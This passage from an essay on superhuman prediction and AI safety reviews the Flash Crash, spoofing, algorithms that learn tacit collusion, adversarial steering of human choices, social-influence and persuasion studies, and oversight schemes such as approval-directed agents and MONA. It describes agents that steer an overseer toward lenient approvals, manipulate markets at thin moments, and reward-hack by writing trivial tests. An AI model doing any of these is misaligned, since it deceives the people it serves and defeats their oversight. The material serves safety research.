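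The program's target was to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The quotation is from the official report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American share and futures markets. Trading at a fixed share of volume is a common way to avoid disturbing a market. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, and the program then sells faster. If 30,000 contracts change hands in one minute, its target for the next is 2,700. If the volume doubles because computers are trading with each other, the target rises to 5,400, although no new buyer has arrived.

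Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, said in his speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that the market had offers to buy about 100,000 E-minis at the start of the day. By mid-afternoon it had fewer than 50,000, by 2:40 about 15,000, and a few minutes later about 1,000. Prices fell 5 per cent in five minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to where it had started.

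Individual shares fared worse. Many trading firms saw prices moving faster than they thought possible, suspected faulty data and stopped trading. Shares in Procter & Gamble, one of the most stable companies in the country, fell by 36 per cent. Berman was struck that a minute earlier, when they were down 23 per cent, there were not $25 million worth of buyers in the entire market. According to the official report, more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

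Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records of every E-mini trade and the account behind it to study the firms that normally buy from sellers and soon resell. Over the four days they examined, these firms' combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The firms could not have absorbed an order to sell 75,000, and could only pass the contracts along until longer-term buyers arrived. The fastest of them, the high-frequency traders, didn't change how they traded when prices collapsed, but their usual behaviour offered little protection against so large a sale.

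### Disputes over the cause

Critics doubted that one order could have done so much. The exchange objected that the order made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest part of the fall. CME Group, which owns the exchange, said the E-mini market kept absorbing orders smoothly while the share markets were in crisis. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the selling program had only posted offers and waited for buyers, so it could not have driven the price down by accepting lower and lower bids.

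Berman replied that the order changed how other traders behaved, and that those changes took a few minutes to spread through the market. Critics were looking for the wrong kind of effect, he said, because investigators had never thought the individual sales lined up with the drops in price, and they didn't. His explanation is plausible, but it makes the order's influence hard to measure, since nobody can rerun the afternoon without it.

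Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* puts more weight on the links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one, which spreads a large sale across all of them. According to INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the research, prices in different markets diverged just before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first. The seller was then relying on buyers in a single market, at great cost. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

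On any of these accounts, the order was an ordinary type of order but unusually large. The exchange described it as legitimate and consistent with market practice, so it would have been on any approved list, and an inspector who read it would have seen a fund reducing its risk. But it produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year. A limit based on how often people place orders of each size might have flagged it, although the same 75,000 contracts split among several funds would have looked less unusual.

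The crash shows that such an order can sometimes help break a fragile market, but not that anyone can predict when a market is that fragile. Still, some of the relevant facts existed that afternoon and were hard to see. Traders received figures only for offers within ten price steps of the latest trade. Berman reports that the offers closest to the current price looked stable for most of the afternoon, even as the total was collapsing. An agent that knew the total and could predict how other firms' programs would respond might have chosen that afternoon for a sale it could have made on any other day. It could also have prepared to buy Procter & Gamble shares at a third below their earlier price.

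### Why spoofing depends on intent

Five years later, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash. Sarao had placed sell orders worth about $200 million, changed or replaced them 19,000 times, and then cancelled them. He pleaded guilty to fraud and *spoofing*. People still dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash.

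A spoofer places orders to give a false impression of supply or demand. To buy cheaply, a spoofer might first post large offers to sell slightly above the current price. Other traders see the offers, conclude that the price is likely to fall, and lower their own prices. The spoofer then buys from them and cancels the offers before anyone accepts them. This works because, as in Kyle's model, market makers have good reason to lower their prices when sellers appear, since some sellers have private information. The spoofer exploits this response by imitating an informed seller.

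American law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade takes place. The definition includes intent because placing and cancelling orders is ordinary. Honest market makers cancel constantly, since an offer made a second ago may be a bad one after the latest news. If cancelling were banned, faster traders could accept these outdated offers, and market makers would offer fewer shares at worse prices. An honest trader and a spoofer may place the same order and cancel it at the same moment, but only the honest trader would have left it in place if nothing had changed.

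Investigators can't observe intent, so they infer it from trading patterns, messages and computer code. If someone repeatedly places large orders on one side of the market, makes small trades on the other, and cancels the large orders moments later, the pattern is probably not a coincidence. Sarao had also modified his trading software to place and cancel orders rapidly. These methods may work less well for an AI trained only to make money. It could learn that placing and cancelling certain orders is profitable without being told to deceive anyone, and there might be no message or line of code that explains why it placed them.

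Better prediction also creates a loophole. Suppose an AI posts offers that it correctly predicts nobody will accept. The offers mislead other traders just as a spoofer's would, but the AI does not plan to cancel them and would complete the sale if its forecast were wrong. It is unclear whether a court would call this spoofing. The law assumes that a trader who wants to avoid a sale must be ready to withdraw the offer, which is reasonable for someone who can't predict what other people will do in the next few seconds.

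### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Rivals normally limit what a well-informed trader can earn. If n insiders all know the true value and compete in one round of Kyle's model, their combined expected profit is

σ_v σ_u × √n / (n + 1).

In the earlier example, a single insider earned $50,000. Two would earn a combined total of about $47,000, ten about $28,700 and a hundred about $9,900. When the share is worth $110, a single insider buys 10,000 shares and moves the price halfway to the true value. Ten competing insiders buy about 31,600 shares in total and move it nine-tenths of the way. Each of them would like the others to trade less but has no reason to trade less alone.

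If the ten all agreed to buy only 1,000 shares each instead of about 3,160, they would together earn what a single insider earns. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simple learning programs can reach a similar outcome without an agreement. They simulated a market in which several informed traders, each run by its own algorithm, trade repeatedly. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the setting as a repeated and generalized version of Kyle's game.

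The algorithms use *Q-learning*, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every order size in every situation. It usually chooses the size with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and adjusts the estimate based on the result. The algorithms cannot communicate, and nothing in their design refers to cooperation. Dou and colleagues nevertheless found that the algorithms earned more than traders competing with one another would, and that prices reflected less of the algorithms' information.

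This can happen in two ways. In the first, the algorithms learn *price-trigger strategies*. They all trade cautiously as long as the price stays within its usual range. If the price moves further than expected, which suggests that one of them has traded aggressively, they all trade aggressively for a while and profits fall. An algorithm that trades aggressively first gains once but loses over the following rounds, so cautious trading ends up with a higher value in its table. This requires a fairly quiet market, because if noise traders often move the price a long way by themselves, a large move is weak evidence of what the other algorithms have done.

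The second way depends on a flaw in how the algorithms learn. A large order can lose a lot of money by bad luck, when noise traders push the price the wrong way. After such a loss, the algorithm underestimates the profit from large orders and rarely tries them again, so it seldom corrects the estimate. Good luck has a less lasting effect, because the algorithm keeps repeating an order it overrates and so corrects the mistake. Since all the algorithms have the same bias, they all drift towards small orders. This works even in a noisy market and doesn't require the algorithms to react to each other.

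In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the researchers deny there was any "agreement, communication, or intent". His point about the word is fair, and it may matter in court, where price-fixing cases usually depend on whether the parties agreed. But the noise traders lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called. The lack of an agreement makes the result worrying, because a law that requires one would not apply, just as a law that requires an intent to cancel may not apply to an AI that has none.

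The algorithms did harm by trading less. Each order was smaller and more cautious than a competing trader's would have been, so an inspector who saw one would have no reason to stop it, and a rule against extreme trades would never apply. To detect the harm, the inspector would have to compare the whole group's behaviour with that of a competitive market, which requires knowing how much each trader knew.

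The simulations are much simpler than a real market. The algorithms face the same kinds of opponent for a very long time, while real traders come and go, use different methods and change them. The first mechanism could grow stronger with a better predictor, which could more accurately infer from prices what its rivals had done. The second should weaken as algorithms learn more efficiently.

### What limits an informed trader

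The most basic limit is that trades move prices. This also applies to an agent that wants to do harm and doesn't care about profit. Suppose the share in Kyle's one-round market is worth $100. To raise the price by $1, the agent must buy 2,000 shares for $1 more than each is worth, so it loses $2,000. To raise the price by $10, it must buy 20,000 shares and lose $200,000. The loss grows with the square of the price increase, and if the market stays open, other informed traders will sell to the agent and bring the price back down.

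The cost falls when the market is thin. If each share moved the price a hundred times as far, the first $1 would cost only $20. On the day of the Flash Crash, offers to buy E-minis fell by about that factor between the morning and 2:45. An order book isn't the same as the price rule in Kyle's model, but the comparison suggests that a hostile agent able to predict when the market will be thin could save most of the money it would otherwise need.

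Rival predictors are a good protection as long as they compete. According to the textbook *Information and Learning in Markets* (Vives, 2009), prices reflect information very quickly when several traders have it and can trade often, because each has a reason to act before the others. Rivals with different information may wait longer, because each can learn from the others' trades. Vives also describes models in which an insider first trades against their own information to mislead the market, then profits from the error. An agent far ahead of everyone else faces less of this competition and has more room for such tricks.

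Exchanges also have *circuit breakers*, rules that stop trading when a price moves too far too fast. After the crash, the SEC approved a trial rule that would pause trading in a stock if its price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes. Berman reported that the rule had paused trading in about a dozen stocks within a few months. A shared rule works better than each firm's private one. On 6 May, many firms' own automatic pauses took effect at different times, so some traders were still sending orders while others were leaving the market.

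A circuit breaker works without anyone knowing why the price moved. It would respond the same way to a hostile AI, a clumsy selling program or a typing error, which makes it useful against a predictor that humans cannot match. But it responds only to sudden movements. In Kyle's continuous market, the price moves steadily towards the true value with the same volatility throughout the day, so an insider could collect the full profit every day without triggering a circuit breaker designed for crashes.

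Catching that insider would require records of who placed each order. In 2010 the SEC had no such records for the whole share market, and Berman's team needed three months to assemble the data for a single afternoon. The agency had already proposed a consolidated audit trail that would follow orders across all markets. With it, an investigator could look for accounts that trade unusually smoothly in one direction. But a pension fund gradually building up a holding also trades this way, and until the share's true value comes out, the investigator may be unable to tell the fund from the insider.

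## Steering people through ordinary choices and signals

Market makers know the next order may come from someone better informed, so they protect themselves by moving their prices. People picking a song or reading the comments under a news story seldom take such precautions. An agent that could predict their reactions to small, normal-looking events might be able to steer them, much as the email assistant exploited a driver's habit of glancing at the phone.

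### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came closest to testing this directly. In two stages, they built a program that steered people's choices by controlling when harmless events happened.

First, they trained a neural network to predict what a person would choose next, given that person's earlier choices and their results. The training data came from people doing the task under normal conditions. Then they froze this model and used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the *adversary*, to steer the first. They used the first network to simulate people because training the adversary on real people would have taken far too long. They used the adversary on real people only after this training.

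In the main task, a person repeatedly chose between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. A smiley face meant the choice had earned a cent, and a sad face meant it had not. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It tried to make the person favour one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so neither was the better choice overall.

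The adversary played against 157 people, who chose the target 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected from equal rewards. It gave the target several rewards early on, then occasional ones to keep the person interested. When the person seemed settled on the target, it assigned rewards to the other square, where the person would never see them. Some people tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, so the adversary waited for such a try and put a reward on the other square immediately afterwards.

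An auditor who counted the rewards would have found 25 on each side every time. Only their timing depended on what the person was about to do, as with the emails sent at a different fatal second each day. Even an agent that fixes all the rewards in advance can choose among about 6 × 10⁴⁶ schedules for a 100-choice session, and specifying one takes 155 bits. With this freedom, the adversary shifted about 20 choices in every 100.

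The second task tested attention. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90 per cent, and not press it for the rare kind. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it couldn't see how the person was responding. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but not so many that people would be on their guard. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

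The third task was a ten-round game of trust. In each round, the person received 20 units of money and could pass some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary chose how much to return. One version, designed to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that chose its repayments at random, but this is a weak comparison because a random partner gives away half of what it receives on average. A cunning human might have done as well. Another version, designed to equalize the two players' earnings, left a smaller gap than either the random partner or the first version.

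Other researchers have since applied the same two stages to the explanations that AI systems give with their advice. Altered explanations moved people's decisions towards the researchers' targets, and people often noticed nothing wrong.

These results depend on having a good model of the people involved. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against *Q-learning*, the method used by the simulated trading algorithms in the previous section, but it reached only 58 per cent when tried on their model of human choice. The adversary trained on the human model reached 76 per cent in simulation but did less well with real people. The researchers suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those who supplied the training data. A more basic problem, they warn, is that an adversary pushes people into situations that seldom arise normally, where the model has had little chance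 to learn what people do.

### A competition to bias choices

The task with the two squares came from a competition that *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced for researchers. Entrants had to bias people's choices as much as possible while giving each option the same 25 rewards. They could use psychological principles, which the organisers called choice architecture, or a mathematical model of how people learn, which the organisers called choice engineering. One track was for reward schedules fixed in advance, and the other was for programs that responded to each person's choices.

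Before the competition, the organisers ran simulations in which the chooser was a Q-learning program. A simple schedule, with the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end, led the program to choose the target 55 per cent of the time. A fixed schedule designed with the correct model of the chooser raised this to 64 per cent, and an adaptive one to 70 per cent. When the designer assumed a different model, the fixed schedule achieved only 53 per cent and the adaptive one 52 per cent. An agent with a detailed but wrong model of someone may therefore steer them less well than one using a simple rule.

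Dan, Loewenstein and Ori Plonsky published the results in 2025. The most effective schedule used a model called CATIE, which combines several tendencies, such as repeating the last choice and following recent trends. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), this schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

That claim seems too sweeping. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the entrants, reports that a fixed schedule based on intuition led people to choose the target option about 64 per cent of the time, not significantly different from the winner in that track. The same team's adaptive program, RaCaS, reached 69.8 per cent, more than any other entry in either track. The two accounts are compatible if Technion UK was describing only the fixed schedules, but among those the best mathematical model had no clear advantage over the best schedule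 based on intuition.

The idea for RaCaS came from colleagues who tried the team's early schedules and kept saying they had worked out the pattern. RaCaS gave people a pattern to find by spacing rewards at regular intervals that slowly lengthened as long as they stayed with the target. If they switched, the sequence became less predictable for a while. The team thinks people enjoyed feeling that they understood what was going on, but acknowledges that ordinary reinforcement might explain some of the effect.

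A rule written by hand did about as well as Dezfouli's neural adversary, and we can't tell why from these two experiments. They used different participants, so the match could be a coincidence. About 70 per cent may be close to the most anyone can achieve with 25 rewards on each side, since people like to try both options now and then. Or the neural network's predictions may not have been good enough to beat a clever psychologist's.

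People in both experiments also had little reason to care which option they chose, because the two squares were interchangeable and a mistake cost a cent. Someone choosing between two jobs usually has reasons for preferring one, and doesn't make the choice a hundred times in a row while a program records each choice.

### Early popularity in the Music Lab

An agent may be able to influence more people by using what they see each other do. The Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), showed how much this can matter. Its 14,341 participants visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

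Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song began with no downloads in every world, and the researchers assigned visitors at random, so the worlds differed only by chance.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among visitors who chose independently. Which songs succeeded also varied between worlds. The best songs, judged by how they did among the independent visitors, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. The gap between popular and unpopular songs and the variation between worlds both grew in a second experiment, where the site listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid.

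Small accidents had large effects in the Music Lab, but nobody there was trying to promote a particular song. The researchers concluded that prediction has "inherent limits" in such a market, however much skill or information someone has. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a clever agent could make any song a hit with a few early downloads, because the agent would have to be able to direct those effects toward the song it chose.

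However, an agent can push an outcome in a chosen direction without being able to predict it exactly. Suppose a bag contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The proportion of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, so nobody can predict it. If an agent adds one red ball before the first draw, it still can't predict the final proportion, but it raises the chance that red ends up in the majority from 50 to 75 per cent. If it waits until the bag holds 50 balls of each colour, adding a red ball raises that chance only to 54 per cent.

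Later work suggests that the order of the list matters more than the numbers beside the songs. The second Music Lab experiment changed both, but follow-up research described in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) separated them. Hogg and Lerman found that an item's position had twice the effect of social influence, and Abeliuk and colleagues found that ranking did more than social influence to make results unpredictable. Another experiment found no social influence, but it offered only ten songs, so visitors could easily try them all without relying on other people's choices.

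Someone who controls the list can also make the outcome much less random. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) analyses a model of a similar market and finds that it becomes entirely predictable if the site ranks songs by quality. The market then converges on hits, and social influence helps it do so. This result comes from a mathematical model and assumes the site knows which songs are good. Still, the limits on an outside forecaster may not apply to a platform, or to an AI that decides what the platform shows first.

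### What one upvote did

Over five months, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave some of 101,281 comments on a news site a single vote up or down to see how it affected other readers. MIT News reported in August 2013 that the next reader of a comment with an added upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it too, and that the comment's final rating was 25 per cent higher on average.

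The 32 per cent is a relative increase. If one reader in 20 would normally vote for a comment, about one in 15 would after the added vote. But the early advantage lasted, and comments given the added vote were 30 per cent more likely than others to end up with a very high rating.

Downvotes had no such lasting effect. Some readers followed them, but others corrected them, and the two reactions cancelled out. Sean Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the upvotes changed how readers voted, as well as attracting readers who were already inclined to be positive.

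Someone could produce this effect on purpose, unlike the accidents in the Music Lab. An agent couldn't tell which comments would become popular, but if it upvoted each of a thousand chosen comments, it could be fairly confident that their ratings would rise on average. It would have to choose topics carefully, because the effect appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT or general news. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab's creators, wondered whether the site was simply a friendly place where people liked to vote up.

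Voting on a comment is a very ordinary action. If a typical reader votes for one comment in 20, an agent that is certain to vote for a particular comment uses 4.3 bits of selection. A whole-plan quantilizer with q = 0.01 has 6.6 bits, enough to guarantee one such vote but not two, so a cap on total selection would work well here. A rule that allows any single vote a human might cast would not limit the campaign.

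Crowds can also undo a false lead. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how this might happen. Most people follow the leader, but enough choose what they think is best to narrow the gap, which gives others a reason to do the same. How often this happens presumably depends on how easily people can judge quality for themselves, as they could in the ten-song experiment.

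### The dispute over nudges

A *nudge* is a small change in how someone presents a choice, such as a reminder or a different default, that leaves the options and their costs much the same. Governments have tested many nudges outside the laboratory, but researchers disagree sharply about how much nudges influence people.

In a review published around the start of 2022, Mertens and colleagues estimated from more than 200 studies that nudges had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If the outcome follows a bell curve, the average nudged person scores higher than about 67 per cent of people who received no nudge. But the estimate may be too high because journals are more likely to publish striking results. A small study that overestimates an effect by chance is more likely to appear in print than one that underestimates it.

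Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, correcting for this problem. They estimated an effect of 0.04, which puts the average nudged person above only about 52 per cent of people who weren't nudged. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.11.

Maier and colleagues' results don't fully support the "no evidence" in their title. In the main analysis, the evidence was almost evenly balanced between some average effect and none. In the analysis of the most precise results, it favoured an effect by about three to one, which is weak evidence. Changing the structure of a choice also looked more promising than giving people information, for which the corrected estimate was zero. Because effects varied considerably between studies, Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges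 may work even if the average one does not. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also disputed the optimistic reading. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, which covers a popular type of nudge that tells people what others do, similarly found that the less precise studies reported too many positive effects.

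A cleaner way to avoid publication bias is to look at every trial an organisation has run, published or not. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) did this for two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States, comparing their 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, with nudges in academic journals. On average, the academic nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points and the government ones by 1.4 points, or 8 per cent of the starting level. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudge.

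An effect of 1.4 percentage points is small but real. An agent that sent such a nudge to a million people would change what 14,000 of them did, though it couldn't identify which ones. DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the results. Most overestimated them, but experienced nudge practitioners were almost perfectly calibrated. So people who know the field can already foresee the average effect of such programmes.

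These averages may understate what a better predictor could do, because government trials mostly test messages that officials thought of, while an AI might test thousands and keep the best. But the AI would then have the same problem as the journals. Suppose the true effects of 1,000 messages vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the AI tests each message on so few people that its estimates have a standard error of 3 points. The message that looks best will seem about 10 points better than average, but its true advantage will be only about 1 point. To find the messages that work, the AI needs much larger tests or a good theory of why people respond.

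### Conversations with persuasive AI

Unlike a letter from a government office, an AI in conversation can answer objections, change its approach and try again. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The version they optimized most heavily for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed with it. When the researchers followed up with some participants a month after an earlier round of conversations, roughly two-fifths of the effect remained.

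These effects are much larger than those of a typical nudge. They came mostly from filling the conversation with factual claims. Tailoring the argument to information about the person added less than one point on average. The systems trained or instructed to be more persuasive also tended to produce more inaccurate claims. Someone checking the transcripts could therefore have found errors, but checking a well-timed email would reveal nothing wrong.

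People's views of candidates are harder to change. *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

The participants in these studies had agreed to talk to an AI about politics, which most people will not do for long in their free time. It is also easier to shift someone's stated opinion than to change what they do. On the other hand, the models date from early 2025 or before, and an assistant that someone consults every day has many more chances to persuade them than it would in a single conversation.

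### Reordering ordinary posts

A social media platform can influence users more subtly, just by deciding which of other people's posts they see first. No single placement would look odd to an inspector, because the posts could appear in any order.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, tested this on X without the company's help. They wrote a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For ten days during the 2024 election campaign, the extension moved such posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. Those who saw fewer of them became about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became about 2 points colder. The researchers compare this with roughly three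 years of ordinary change in the United States.

The effect on any one person is small, but someone can choose its direction. The researchers chose what to move and predicted the direction of the result, and they did not need to know how a particular user would react to a particular post.

In another, longer experiment on X, *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions on several current issues, though their party loyalties did not change. Users who switched it off did not move back. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. A temporary change in ranking may therefore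 have effects that last after it ends, as an early vote does.

By contrast, Guess and colleagues (2023) found no significant change in polarization when they gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. Replacing one general-purpose ranking with another is less targeted than moving a chosen kind of post, which may explain part of the difference in results. The platforms, years and measures also differed.

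### From one person to a society

The best evidence that an individual can be steered comes from repeated, low-stakes choices with quick feedback. Whether this is dangerous depends on whether the agent needs most choices to go its way or all of them. If it can raise the chance of each choice it wants from 50 to 70 per cent, and the choices are independent, it will almost always get a majority of 100 choices. But it will get ten particular choices in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. That is nearly 30 times the rate without steering, but a long plan that depends on every choice would still usually fail.

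An agent could achieve many worthwhile goals by influencing most of a person's choices rather than all of them. For example, a manager who approves an AI's requests all day makes repeated choices with quick feedback, and an agent that wanted more lenient approvals would not need to influence every one. Nobody has shown that a program could influence an experienced manager as much as it influenced people clicking on squares for a cent. There is also hardly any evidence that well-timed ordinary events could determine a single important decision, such as whether to marry or whom to hire. An agent could look for people who were already undecided, much as the chess helper waited for positions where one good move would matter, but it would have to recognise them.

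An agent can expect to shift a group's average by a small and roughly known amount. The evidence for this is fairly strong because it comes from large randomized experiments in real settings. It doesn't extend to choosing which song becomes a hit or which rumour spreads, except perhaps for an agent that controls the ranking and can keep adjusting it as results come in.

There is much less evidence about steering a whole society. No experiment has tried to steer a country for years, and the longest of those above lasted months. Researchers also changed only some users' feeds, so the results don't show how friends, journalists and opponents would respond if the whole population were influenced. Small effects might fade or build on each other.

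An agent might need to influence only a small share of people to change what a society decides. If one voter in 200 switches from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by one percentage point, and some elections are closer than that. Polls show roughly which elections those will be, but campaigns read the same polls and spend money in the same places, so the agent would be trying to sway voters where everyone else was already trying hardest.

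## Choosing actions by what a human can foresee

The email assistant is dangerous because it can tell apart actions that look the same to everyone else. Quantilizers and KL penalties let it use that foresight to choose actions, but limit how far it can shift the odds. In 2014 Paul Christiano, who had taken part in the hurricane debate, proposed using human judgement to choose actions instead. His *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly a particular person, its overseer, would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

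Such an agent can't take an action merely because it will work. At chess it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good and pass over a winning move that looks to the overseer like a blunder. Its decisions have to look good to both, so the overseer's weaker judgment limits how good they can be. The overseer still gains something, because recognising a good plan is usually easier than thinking of one.

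In the email example, an overseer who knows nothing about the cyclist would give all 1,024 seconds the same rating. The agent may know which second is fatal, but the ratings give it no reason to choose that one. If it breaks the tie at random, the accident rate is the same as when a human chooses the second. If it uses some other goal to break the tie, that goal could again lead it to choose the fatal second.

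Christiano also suggested asking what the overseer would say *if they understood the current situation*. Someone who understood that a cyclist was about to swerve would give that second a very low rating, so the agent would avoid it. Its extra knowledge would then make it safer than the human. But this works only if the agent counts the cyclist among the things the overseer would understand.

Christiano expected mistakes in the ratings to do less damage than mistakes in a goal. If a bored overseer barely looks at the proposals, the agent will do careless work, but it won't act against anyone. An agent that can't predict a rating can ask for one, much as Cohen and colleagues' imitator does, as long as the overseer approves of being asked. Christiano was more worried about the words "at length". A person who thought about a question for a thousand years might come to care about very different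 things, so he preferred to imagine the overseer thinking for a few hours at a desk.

The overseer's ratings also need to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent drives across. If the overseer instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and falling into the river 0, driving across still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent takes the detour.

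### When the agent knows more than its judge

In the bridge case, the overseer knew more than the agent. Oversight is harder when the agent knows more, and researchers call this the problem of *informed oversight*. In Arbital's entry *Informed oversight*, an agent A produces an output y, and an overseer B rewards it with B(y). The overseer wants A to maximize the true value U(y). This works if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means roughly that A can't tell where B's ratings are too high or too low. If A can tell, it gets more reward by producing outputs that B overrates.

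The overseer can be cleverer than the agent and still have this problem. For example, an editor who writes far better than an assistant may still not notice that the assistant copied a paragraph from a book the editor has never read.

According to Christiano, the overseer needs to know everything the agent knows, but nothing more. Suppose an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. If neither the agent nor the overseer knows which, the overseer can rate the boxes equally without making the agent's choice any worse. If only the agent knows, equal ratings give it no reason to pick the diamond, so its knowledge goes unused, and a rival developer whose AI just pursues diamonds will do better.

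One possible remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's thought processes. LessWrong's copy of the entry, *informed oversight*, notes that the overseer would then have to understand something about how the agent's mind works. Another is to reward the agent for producing its output in a provably random way. That would suit the email assistant, since a public lottery could pick the second, but it doesn't seem to extend to tasks where the output must be good as well as random.

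Christiano hoped to keep overseers well enough informed by strengthening them and their agents together in small steps, with each generation of AI helping people judge the next. This approach became known as Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA). A later forum post, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, revisits approval-directed agents for readers who doubt that IDA could produce them. It warns that building an AI that does only what its supervisors would want is much harder than it sounds.

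### One step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s learns to choose the action a that maximizes

reward now + expected sum of later rewards.

If blocking a camera today makes cheating possible tomorrow, tomorrow's reward teaches the agent to block the camera. MONA replaces the second term:

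reward now + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what happens next. The reward at each step affects only how the agent learns to act at that step. An agent that knows how to set up a trick therefore gains nothing by doing so, unless the first step looks good to the overseer.

MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of what influences what to show that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its immediate situation, its immediate reward and its approval. The agent can still gain by impressing the overseer with a bad action, so MONA won't stop dialogue systems from flattering their users, which takes only one step. MONA also changes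 only what training rewards, so a model that had acquired a goal in some other way might still pursue it over many steps.

### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues built three small environments in which they knew how an agent could cheat. In each, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether later rewards could influence earlier actions.

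In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. For example, if a program has to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, ten isosceles triangles are correct tests, but code that always answers "true" will pass them. This model's measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The pattern held over ten training runs of each method.

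The second environment was a loan office. The model first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only the summary. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time.

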